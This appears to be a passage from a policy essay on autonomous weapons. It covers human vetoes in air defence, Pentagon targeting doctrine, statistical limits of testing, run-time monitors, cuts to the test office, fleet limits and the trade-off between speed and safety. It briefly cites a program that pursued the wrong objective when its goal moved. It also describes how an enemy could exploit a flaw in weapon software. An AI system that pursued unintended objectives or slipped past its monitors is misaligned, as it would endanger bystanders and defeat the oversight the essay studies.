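People are also bad at supervising a system that almost never errs. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The longer the system performs well, the less its supervisors check it, and they lose the practice they would need to take over. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He adds that American forces have long claimed "positive human control" over such weapons when this meant little more than having someone in the seat.

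A veto can still save lives, even if it stops only 41% of wrongful attacks. One that comes too late for the first aircraft may save the next, provided that someone is listening for the call to cease fire and has the authority to act on it. Gettysburg fired at a second jet about a minute after the first, and the F-15Es over Kuwait went down in a single incident. Software tends to repeat a mistake on every similar track until someone intervenes.

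### The case for weapons without a veto

Hawley does not oppose near-autonomous air defence. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on examining each engagement could be overwhelmed, and people on the defended side would die. He calls this the opposite of overtrust, because the crew trusts the system too little to let it do what the situation requires. In the six-track example, requiring human approval let 1.7 missiles through, while automatic fire let none through.

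A supporter of fully automatic defence can go further and argue that a veto adds little when the whole attack lasts 16 seconds. An operator with no time to examine the evidence mostly ends up taking the blame, and a nervous one may cancel a correct engagement. On this view, a force should put its effort into preset limits and testing instead of staffing a veto that nobody can use well.

The argument is good where few friendly or civilian aircraft can be present and the threat looks unlike anything else. Ballistic missiles fit this description best because they are much faster than aircraft and follow a different path. Yet the F/A-18 was shot down after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A limit on target type offers no protection when the software gets the type wrong. Limits on place and time are more robust because they don't depend on recognising the target, but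 they require friendly pilots to keep to their corridors and someone to tell the battery's crew when the corridors change.

A force that removes the operator's veto also loses the chance to halt a series of errors, which could occur across several batteries if they run the same faulty software. Even a force that accepts automatic fire therefore has reason to keep a way of stopping it. But it should not count that control as protection for the first aircraft targeted by mistake unless tests with real crews have shown that they can use it in the time available.

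A system can also combine operator approval with automatic fire. A battery might engage ballistic missiles automatically inside a closed zone, require the operator's consent to engage anything that could be an aircraft, and show the operator its least certain tracks first. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave the crew few points at which to influence a decision. A system with more such points would direct the crew's limited time to the decisions where a person can make a difference, but it would also be harder to learn.

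### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the story. A new chapter describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. It also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

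The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that use AI but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that military leaders have similarly distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

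"Human monitoring" could mean that a person has a veto and enough time and information to use it, or only that a person is watching a screen. "Actions" is equally broad. An AI system that starts a search for new satellite pictures removes very little human control, while one that starts an attack removes a great deal. Directive 3000.09 still requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon.

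The air-defence record supports automatic action mainly where waiting would be fatal, and it rarely would be in the planned attacks that make up much of joint targeting. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a new target about every 86 seconds, too fast for one person to check each target properly. But ten teams sharing the work equally would have had about 14 minutes for each target.

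Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In planned attacks, whether people can keep up depends largely on how many people a commander assigns and how many targets the commander wants to hit in a day. Replacing approval with monitoring in these attacks would remove a check that the force usually has time to make.

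## Testing before fielding and limits on use

A crew with only seconds to catch an autonomous weapon's mistakes will miss some, so much of the safety work has to happen before anyone activates the weapon. A force can make failure less likely, mainly through design and testing, and can limit the damage from a failure by restricting where the weapon operates, for how long and in what numbers. Tests are good at finding common failures, but they can't reliably rule out rare ones, so even a weapon that has passed every test needs limits on its use.

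### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon has probability *p* of attacking each harmless track it meets. If it meets *n* of them in testing, and the trials are independent, the chance that it attacks none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

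The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and below 1 in 100,000 about 300,000. At 50 trials a day, the larger test would last more than 16 years.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If it does fail, its developers have a strong motive to argue that the failed trial was unrepresentative and shouldn't count. They may be right, but the formula no longer holds if they can discount failures after seeing them.

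In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties. Ruling out a rate that high in advance would have taken about 60,000 trials without a friendly shootdown, more than all the sorties used to calculate it.

Trials don't have to involve firing. A battery can watch ordinary air traffic with its launchers disconnected while the software records what it would have attacked. This produces thousands of cheap trials a day, but they are not independent, because a hundred airliners on the same route in the same weather test nearly the same thing. If tracks come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then *n* tracks are worth roughly

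*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, a clean record on 300,000 tracks is worth about 27,500 trials. The bound is then about 1 in 9,200 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Testers can also use fewer trials than the formula suggests by choosing hard cases. If only one encounter in 100 is difficult, and the weapon never errs on the easy ones, then 3,000 clean trials on difficult encounters are enough to support an overall error rate below 1 in 100,000. This requires knowing which encounters are difficult and how often they will occur in war.

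### Why the rate in war can be worse

A simulator can run a million engagements overnight, but a weapon that passes them all has only been shown to fail rarely in the situations simulated. If the simulator leaves out one wartime situation in 1,000, and the weapon fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000 however many simulations it passes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Everyone on the programme could have anticipated the crossing, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software.

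Large programs also contain coding errors. Scharre cites a 2004 textbook that put the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and the best rates after rigorous internal testing at 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would mean at least 2,000 errors even at the lowest of those rates. Most would be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones.

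Software updates weaken the evidence because the trials tested the old version. Strictly, each update resets the number of relevant trials to zero. A force can recover much of the lost evidence by replaying its recorded tracks through the new version. If the old and new versions make the same decision on 300,000 independent tracks, they probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tracks of that kind. Replay works less well for a drone that steers itself, because the new version may take a different path, for which there is no recorded sensor data.

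Learned components are harder to test than hand-written rules. If a rule makes a weapon ignore anything slower than 200 kilometres an hour, a tester can check speeds just above and below the limit and be fairly confident about other speeds. A neural network has no such limit for the tester to look up. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as familiar objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Networks have improved greatly since then, but the 2026 radar study discussed earlier still found confident misidentification of vehicles missing from the library. Testing a network on more examples helps most when the new examples differ from the old ones.

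The formula assumes that wartime encounters resemble a random draw from the test conditions, but an adapting enemy can choose the encounters. An enemy who discovers what triggers a flaw can exploit it reliably, even if ordinary traffic would trigger it only once in 100,000 tracks. For instance, if a drone attacks whatever emits a certain radar signal, an enemy could put a cheap transmitter with that signal on the roof of a hospital. Testers should pay a team to look for such tricks, but a team that finds nothing in three months has not established any failure rate.

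### Monitors and proofs

Engineers can add a run-time monitor, which is a separate, simpler program that checks the weapon's behaviour during use and blocks or ends any engagement that breaks a rule. The F-16's ground-collision system works similarly. It checks whether the jet is about to hit the ground, regardless of why the pilot is diving.

A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the main software fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. Testers then provoke 30 failures, and the monitor catches them all, which puts its miss rate below about 1 in 10. Together, the software and monitor should let through fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters. Showing this would otherwise take 30,000 clean trials. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.) The calculation only holds if real failures resemble the provoked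 ones. If the monitor relies on the same camera as the main software, for example, both may miss the same person in fog.

For some properties, engineers can go further and prove that the software will always stay within a formal safety envelope, a precisely defined set of permitted conditions. For example, they might prove that a drone will never attack outside certain coordinates, provided its navigation is accurate to within 200 metres. If the drone flies at 50 metres per second and needs two seconds to break off, the software has to treat the boundary as 300 metres closer than it is. The proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. But an enemy can transmit false satellite-navigation signals that push the navigation error beyond 200 metres, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

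Nobody can write a comparable proof that a drone will never attack a bus, because nobody can define a bus exactly in terms of camera pixels. Monitors and proofs therefore help most with position, time, speed and the number of shots, and least with identification, where the worst mistakes happen.

### The directive's testing rules

American policy requires two main kinds of test for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Department of Defense buys them. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, both must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. The standard of testing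 has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do little damage can be fielded with less evidence.

After the first round of operational testing, the rules require the weapon's owner to keep collecting data and to check that later changes haven't degraded any critical safety feature, using automated tools where feasible. If an update creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode, that state needs its own tests. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. The owner also has to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, since a weapon can become unsafe in a new place even if its code hasn't changed.

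Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This can conflict with the retesting rule, because if a unit's drones start attacking the wrong vehicles, it needs a fix that day, but gathering adequate evidence that the fix is safe may take weeks. The directive requires "appropriate" retesting and leaves the amount to judgement. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews that some autonomous weapons require, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

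### Cuts to the test office

Much of this work depends on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. For autonomous weapons, the office oversees test standards, decides which later changes need more operational testing and evaluates whether the systems on its oversight list have met the standards.

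On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", which he linked to slower deployment of the best systems. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

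Sources differ on how many civilian positions the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts. The staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds up to 89. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff in post. All three sources agree that the order left room for 30 civilians. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO.

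The budget has so far fallen much less than the staff. Critics and news reports describe a cut of nearly 80%, but the Pentagon's budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026) shows only a small fall until 2027.

| Spending line, in millions of dollars | 2025, actual | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
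| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | none |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The 2027 request is two-thirds below the 2026 budget. Of the budget lines that would remain, live-fire testing would have the deepest cut. This testing examines how well equipment withstands attack and how much damage munitions do, which protects troops but has little to do with whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a bus. Cuts to operational testing and analysis are more likely to affect unintended engagements.

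The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Military Times, citing GAO's findings, reported that only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track purchasing route were on the list in February 2026. A weapon off the list still has to pass tests, but the service that wants to buy it has more say in judging whether the results are good enough.

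GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a contract stopped. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify a case of this, and one would be hard to find because the people who would have documented the fault have left.

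By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defence official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The risk is real because software can now combine scattered details much faster than an analyst could. But the reports also gave testers influence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, said that press coverage and attention from Congress made everyone more accountable. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the clout to get problems fixed.

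Congress has objected to parts of the plan. In a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, note that a law passed after the reorganisation requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties, and argue that the department is not doing so. In a December 2025 report, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, partly with digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The department fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations. Testing this way could produce better evidence sooner, but someone still has to check the digital twin against the real weapon.

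### Scharre's account of operational risk

Paul Scharre published his 2016 report at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, when he could still write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". He considers what happens after testing has missed something. He separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, and asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person can correct it.

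That damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to stop it. For a fleet with a shared fault, the number of wrongful attacks is roughly

*N* × min(*s*, *kt*),

where *N* is the number of copies in use, *s* the shots each one carries, *k* the number of wrongful attacks per hour from a faulty copy and *t* the hours until someone stops it. If 200 drones carry four missiles each, make two wrongful attacks an hour and go unchecked for three hours, they will use up their ammunition in 800 wrongful attacks. If someone can stop them after 15 minutes, the number is about 100.

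Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must launch it at a known or likely radar. Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty sensor, the Harpy would be more likely to come across something it should not attack, even though each can destroy only one target. A HARM crew can also stop firing after the first mistake, whereas Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. A reusable drone with several missiles would be even more dangerous. Because it can return, a government might also send it on patrol during a crisis, when a single mistaken attack could start a war.

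Identical copies of an autonomous system can fail together. A force of 200 drones might make an average of 12 wrongful attacks per mission. If the drones' errors are independent, nearly every mission will include some, and commanders will soon notice. But the same average could come from a shared fault that has no effect on 94% of missions and makes every drone attack the wrong target on the other 6%. The force would then have a 54% chance of completing ten missions without a wrongful attack, but sooner or later all 200 drones would make one on the same mission. Testing 200 copies on one day gives little protection against such a fault, because they all share the same software and weather.

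Scharre contrasts this with human error. People differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. This is true of slips and misjudgements, but less true of errors that come from shared training or records. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the same labels, and any planner who used the database behind the Minab strike would have found the school listed as a military target. Software also has an advantage over people here, because engineers can correct every copy with a single update if they know about the fault and the copies can receive the update.

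### Twelve wrongful attacks or a tenth of one

A simple invented example shows how much limits can achieve. A weapon makes 0.01 wrongful attacks per system-hour, or one for every 100 hours that one copy operates. The expected number on a mission is the rate times the number of systems times the hours:

0.01 × 200 × 6 = 12

for 200 systems over six hours, and

0.01 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.1

for 20 systems over half an hour. The smaller mission has about a 10% chance of any wrongful attack. To get the same result on the large mission by improving the weapon, engineers would have to cut its error rate to one in 12,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 36,000 clean system-hours.

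The smaller mission also provides only 10 system-hours of searching instead of 1,200. If the force needs all 1,200, it has to fly 120 small missions, and the expected total is again 12 wrongful attacks. Splitting up the work doesn't reduce the harm by itself, but it helps if someone examines the results after each mission and stops when something goes wrong. A force that did this would make about one wrongful attack, on average, before it stopped. It would also have completed less than a tenth of the search, and would need a fix before continuing. If nobody can find out what the drones hit, because the target area is behind enemy lines, splitting up the search delays it without reducing the harm.

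### Limits on where, when and what

An area limit keeps the weapon away from people it might harm and gives planners a defined place to check for them, but targets can leave the area. A tank formation travelling at speed *v* could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. At 30 kilometres an hour, a scouting report that is 20 minutes old leaves 314 square kilometres to search, while one that is five minutes old leaves less than 20. Faster scouting therefore lets a commander set a much tighter limit without losing the target. Area limits fail when navigation fails or when planners are wrong about what is inside the boundary. For example, a boundary drawn around the old naval base at Minab would have included the school.

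Time limits matter partly because information goes out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock. But loitering weapons are often used because they can fly for a long time. A radar crew that sees a HARM anti-radiation missile coming can switch off for five minutes, whereas a Harpy loitering overhead may keep the radar off for hours, which can be as useful to the attacker as destroying it. A clock is much more reliable than an image classifier, so the limit rarely fails. The danger is that when time runs out, the weapon may crash into a house, or land with a live warhead that someone later picks up.

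Restricting the type of target reduces the number of objects that can trigger an attack. It also encourages the enemy to use objects that are not on the list, for example by moving troops in ordinary trucks. The limit depends on how well the weapon recognises the type, as the American F/A-18 pilot's death in 2003 showed. Some types are easier to recognise than others. Military radars give off distinctive signals, and very few civilian objects are as large and hot as a warship. A commander can reduce the remaining risk by also restricting the area, for example by using a weapon that might mistake fishing boats for landing craft only where there are no fishing boats.

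### Limits on shots and fleet size

A cap on shots limits the damage each copy of a faulty weapon can do, even if nobody notices the fault. A weapon could fire once and then wait for permission to fire again, which would let an operator see the first result. In an attack on fixed targets, that might add a few minutes per target, but for a ship facing ten missiles, a cap of four shots could be fatal. The cap also limits attacks rather than casualties, so it gives little protection when one missile is enough to sink a ferry. And it applies to each copy separately, so 200 weapons with one shot each can still make 200 wrongful attacks.

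The more autonomous weapons a military fields, the more reliable each one needs to be, and American policy is moving towards much larger fleets. In October Hegseth asked for about $50 billion to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The department counts mine-detection tools as autonomous systems, so only some of these would be autonomous weapons. If 10,000 weapons each operate for an hour a day, keeping wrongful attacks below one a month requires a rate below one per 300,000 hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate in testing would take about 900,000 hours without a wrongful attack.

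Small fleets give up the advantage of numbers. If a defender can shoot down 15 drones, five get through from an attack of 20, and 185 from an attack of 200. A force can keep some of that advantage by limiting how many weapons run the same software. It might update 20 drones first and wait for results before updating the rest, or mix drones from different companies. But different drones may share a vision program or a map, and unless the force has checked for such common parts, a single fault may affect many more drones than it expects.

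### Automatic termination

The directive requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it can't complete an engagement within its limits of time, area and other conditions. Designers have to decide what should trigger this. An expired timer, a crossed boundary or a lost radio link is easy to detect, but a wrong identification is much harder, because a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence has no internal sign of the error.

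Every trigger for termination also gives the enemy a possible defence. If drones abort their attack when they lose satellite navigation, a jammer protects a headquarters as well as a missile battery would, and costs less. Termination can also be dangerous when it leaves a ship undefended. If termination fails, the weapon can harm its own side without firing. Scharre compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog, because nobody can safely enter the area until the weapon runs out of fuel.

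The most useful way to stop weapons that share a fault is to give them permissions that expire. Each weapon works only while it keeps receiving a renewal signal, so headquarters can stop the whole fleet by no longer sending it. Suppose a fault makes each of 200 drones attack the wrong target once an hour, and headquarters notices at once. If permissions last ten minutes, the drones could still attack wrong targets up to about 33 times before the last permission expires. One-minute permissions would cut that to about three, but an enemy could then ground the whole fleet by jamming the signal for a minute.

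## The argument that delay is also a risk

Soldiers may die while a weapon is being tested because they don't have it yet. People who want to field autonomous military systems faster make four claims: rivals are already fielding them, forces without them will lose soldiers and perhaps wars, safety reviews cause much of the delay, and waiting does more harm than the faults that extra testing would remove. Their conclusion depends on all four claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

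As with setting an engagement threshold, an official who reviews weapons can make two kinds of error, approving a bad weapon or holding back a good one. If a bad weapon kills someone, investigators look for whoever approved it, but hardly anyone asks who was reviewing a good weapon if soldiers die before it is approved. This gives officials a motive to be too cautious. Tomer Atzili, who leads work on advanced AI in the Department of the Navy's information office, similarly said that the department had traditionally focused on the "risk of action" and paid less attention to the "risk of inaction", according to MeriTalk.

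### The January 2026 strategy memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted this argument in an AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) summarises the premise as the belief that whichever side learns and fields fastest will win.

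The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive realistic operational testing, which Congress requires. It could perhaps waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is only policy, though the memo does not mention it. Hegseth also wants the military to be using the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

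*The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, by Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology and not by how reliable the technology is. This is slightly overstated, because the memo also asks for measures of "mission impact", though none that count wrongful attacks or other errors. An office could therefore look better in its monthly report by fielding a faulty system quickly than by fixing the fault first.

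### What "alignment" means in the memo

Hegseth does not define alignment. In AI research, it means making a system pursue the objectives its users intend, and CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reads the memo's sentence that way. CNAS describes a program that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When experimenters moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end. The radar networks in Shaya's study had a similar fault, because they recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them. Such a system can pass its tests and then fail in a new place, and greater capability may only make it better at pursuing the wrong objective.

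Hegseth's speech three days later suggests another meaning. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the line about imperfect alignment directly follows a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In a large bureaucracy, alignment can mean that every office involved has agreed to a plan. Hegseth may have meant only that the department should act before its committees finish agreeing.

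Neither text settles which meaning is intended. The technical meaning is more natural in a strategy for AI models. A later Navy strategy repeats the trade-off, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also takes it to refer to the systems themselves. But the speech does support the bureaucratic reading. The difference matters because acting without every committee's consent is an ordinary management choice, while fielding systems that may pursue the wrong objective means accepting a risk about how machines will behave in war.

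The memo gives no estimate of either risk, and makes the same claim about projects ranging from office chatbots to software for "kill chain execution". The claim is easy to believe for a chatbot that drafts emails. The memo also treats testing as something that slows the department down.

### What rivals are fielding

There is good evidence that rivals are adopting military AI. The Decoder reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces and found work on uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition. These requests show what the armed forces want to buy or test, but not what their units already have.

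There is less evidence on weapons that choose their own targets. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research group GovAI, found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, but that the vast majority depend on a human pilot. Russia's V2U may be an exception. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. That is a reason to prepare, but also to test any system against such attacks before fielding it.

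### Gains and failures in Ukraine

The best evidence that autonomy helps a force comes from drones that can keep flying when jamming cuts their link to the pilot. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone.

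At the midpoint of each range, a unit would have to launch 200 drones without the guidance to get 30 to their targets, and 40 with it. If a plain drone cost $700, the unit would spend $140,000 without the guidance and $40,000 with it, modules included. Fewer launches should also expose its crews less.

These gains come mostly from semi-autonomous weapons, so they are a strong argument for fielding automatic guidance quickly but provide little evidence on whether software should select targets. Steckler also notes that precision remained low, so a drone that reached its target may still have missed it. The figures count drones, so they do not show how many soldiers the guidance saved.

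Ukraine's experience also shows the risk of fielding weapons before they are ready. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes early drones from American start-ups as error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam with fairly basic equipment. Steckler attributes the Switchblade's poor performance there partly to limited initial testing, which had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. Ukrainian troops criticised the American systems and relied on the start-ups' drones only to a limited extent. Some American companies later succeeded by developing and testing their drones at the front.

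Advocates of speed can fairly say that the front in Ukraine was a better place to test weapons than any range at home. But Ukraine was fighting an invasion, which made waiting more dangerous. A cheap drone that misses its target along a front line that civilians have left also endangers fewer bystanders than an air-defence missile fired near an airport. Steckler accepts that troops can test cheap drones in the field and update them quickly, while an advanced fighter may need years of evaluation.

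It is harder to show that forces without AI lose wars. According to Steckler, American forces used software to speed up their work and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but did not achieve strategic success. Abou-Elias and Hartung compare today's promises with the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, whose sensors the Viet Cong defeated with fairly simple countermeasures. Better technology may not be enough to win, but neither case shows that a force can safely do without it.

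### Where the delay comes from

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, and testing is only one of them. The others include technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity and the difficulty of making systems work together. The Army took 12 years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace its physical fitness test, even though the change needed no weapons safety review.

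The Replicator programme is a better example. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The armed services insisted on existing contracts, a committee chose the drones, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Weak manufacturing also contributed, but none of these causes was a safety review.

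Some cases support the complaint about testing. An urgent request to the Navy in 2011 led to the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed surveillance helicopter. It flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after further development and assessment. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, lists long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine among the reasons laser-guided bombs took so long to become central to American operations.

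Even in such cases, shorter testing would not necessarily have produced a working weapon sooner. A series of accidents grounded the Fire Scout fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy later retired the aircraft. The THAAD missile-defence system began flight tests in 1995 and failed them for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. If the military had skipped the tests, it would have fielded the interceptors earlier, but they would have missed their targets.

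The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), an American attack drone, shows how fast the Pentagon can field a weapon. Its maker won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But engineers had copied it from Iran's Shahed, a design already proven in war, so its schedule is a weaker guide to how long a new design should take.

On balance, this evidence suggests that safety reviews are not the main cause of delay. If reviews account for three months of a two-year wait, abolishing them still leaves a wait of 21 months. Putting the same effort into contracts or factories might save more time without making any weapon less safe.

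### Faster tests instead of fewer

Most critics accept that the Pentagon is too slow. Steckler wants it to modernise testing and oversight, with more money for test ranges and for teams that attack a system to find its flaws. In this view, cutting testers could slow adoption, because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. A bad accident can also take a weapon out of service for longer than the skipped test would have taken. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred every battery from firing without its permission.

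Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that culture underlies all the other obstacles. Steckler gives the example of an Army project that paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones. The Army kept it going for about a decade, even though units had begun deploying without the Shadows. Honest reports from those units might have saved years, because that kind of delay comes from ignoring test evidence rather than collecting too much of it.

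Evaluation specialists have other objections to the 30-day target for new models. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, points out that general-purpose models change constantly and their reliability varies greatly between tasks, so a single test before fielding is no longer enough. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* proposes approving models for specific uses, after statistical tests in each mission's conditions, instead of declaring them safe for government in general. That could also save time, since a model for scheduling repairs would not have to wait for the evidence needed for targeting. Atzili, who warned about the risk of inaction, also wants continuous testing for misalignment and for changes in the data.

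### When waiting saves more lives

An invented example shows what the comparison between delay and faults depends on. A new weapon would save 4 lives a month if a force fielded it today, but it would also wrongly take 2. Three months of testing would let engineers cut the 2 to 0.5. Over a period of *T* months, the net number of lives saved is

(4 − 2) × *T* if the force fields it at once, and

(4 − 0.5) × (*T* − 3) if it waits for the tests.

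Over 24 months, fielding at once saves a net 48 lives and waiting saves 73.5. Over six months, the figures are 12 and 10.5. The two policies save the same number of lives over seven months, so fielding at once is better only if the force will need the weapon for less time than that.

The force could also make limited use of the weapon during testing, at half of both initial rates. This adds one net life saved per month for three months, bringing the totals to 76.5 and 13.5.

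| Policy | Net lives saved over 6 months | Net lives saved over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Field at once, without testing | 12 | 48 |
| Test for three months, then field | 10.5 | 73.5 |
| Limited use during testing, then full use | 13.5 | 76.5 |
| Test for three months, but find nothing to fix | 6 | 42 |
| Limited use during testing, but find nothing to fix | 9 | 45 |
| Full use during testing, then fix the weapon | 16.5 | 79.5 |

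If testing finds nothing to fix, the three-month wait results in six more deaths than fielding at once. The force can't know beforehand whether testing will find something, so it has to estimate the odds. Over 24 months, waiting is better on average if testing has more than about a 19% chance of producing the improvement. Over six months, waiting is worse even if the improvement is certain.

The last row supports the case for speed. If limited use grows into full use while testing continues, the result improves, because even the unfixed weapon saves more people than it kills. But once everyone has the weapon, the force may stop testing or never install the fix. If that happens on the first day, the total over 24 months falls from 79.5 back to 48.

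But the example assumes that the force already knows the weapon's error rate, which is one of the things tests are meant to establish. Suppose the unfixed weapon would actually take 20 lives a month. If nobody stopped it, three months of full use would lead to a net loss of 48 lives, and limited use to a net loss of 24. Limited use therefore saves a few lives fewer than full use if the early estimates are right, but halves the net loss if they are badly wrong.

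The example also treats a life saved and a life wrongly taken as equal. A force that gives three times as much weight to wrongful deaths would count the unfixed weapon as doing net harm, so it should wait rather than use the weapon during testing. The legal limits on attacks still apply, whatever the totals.

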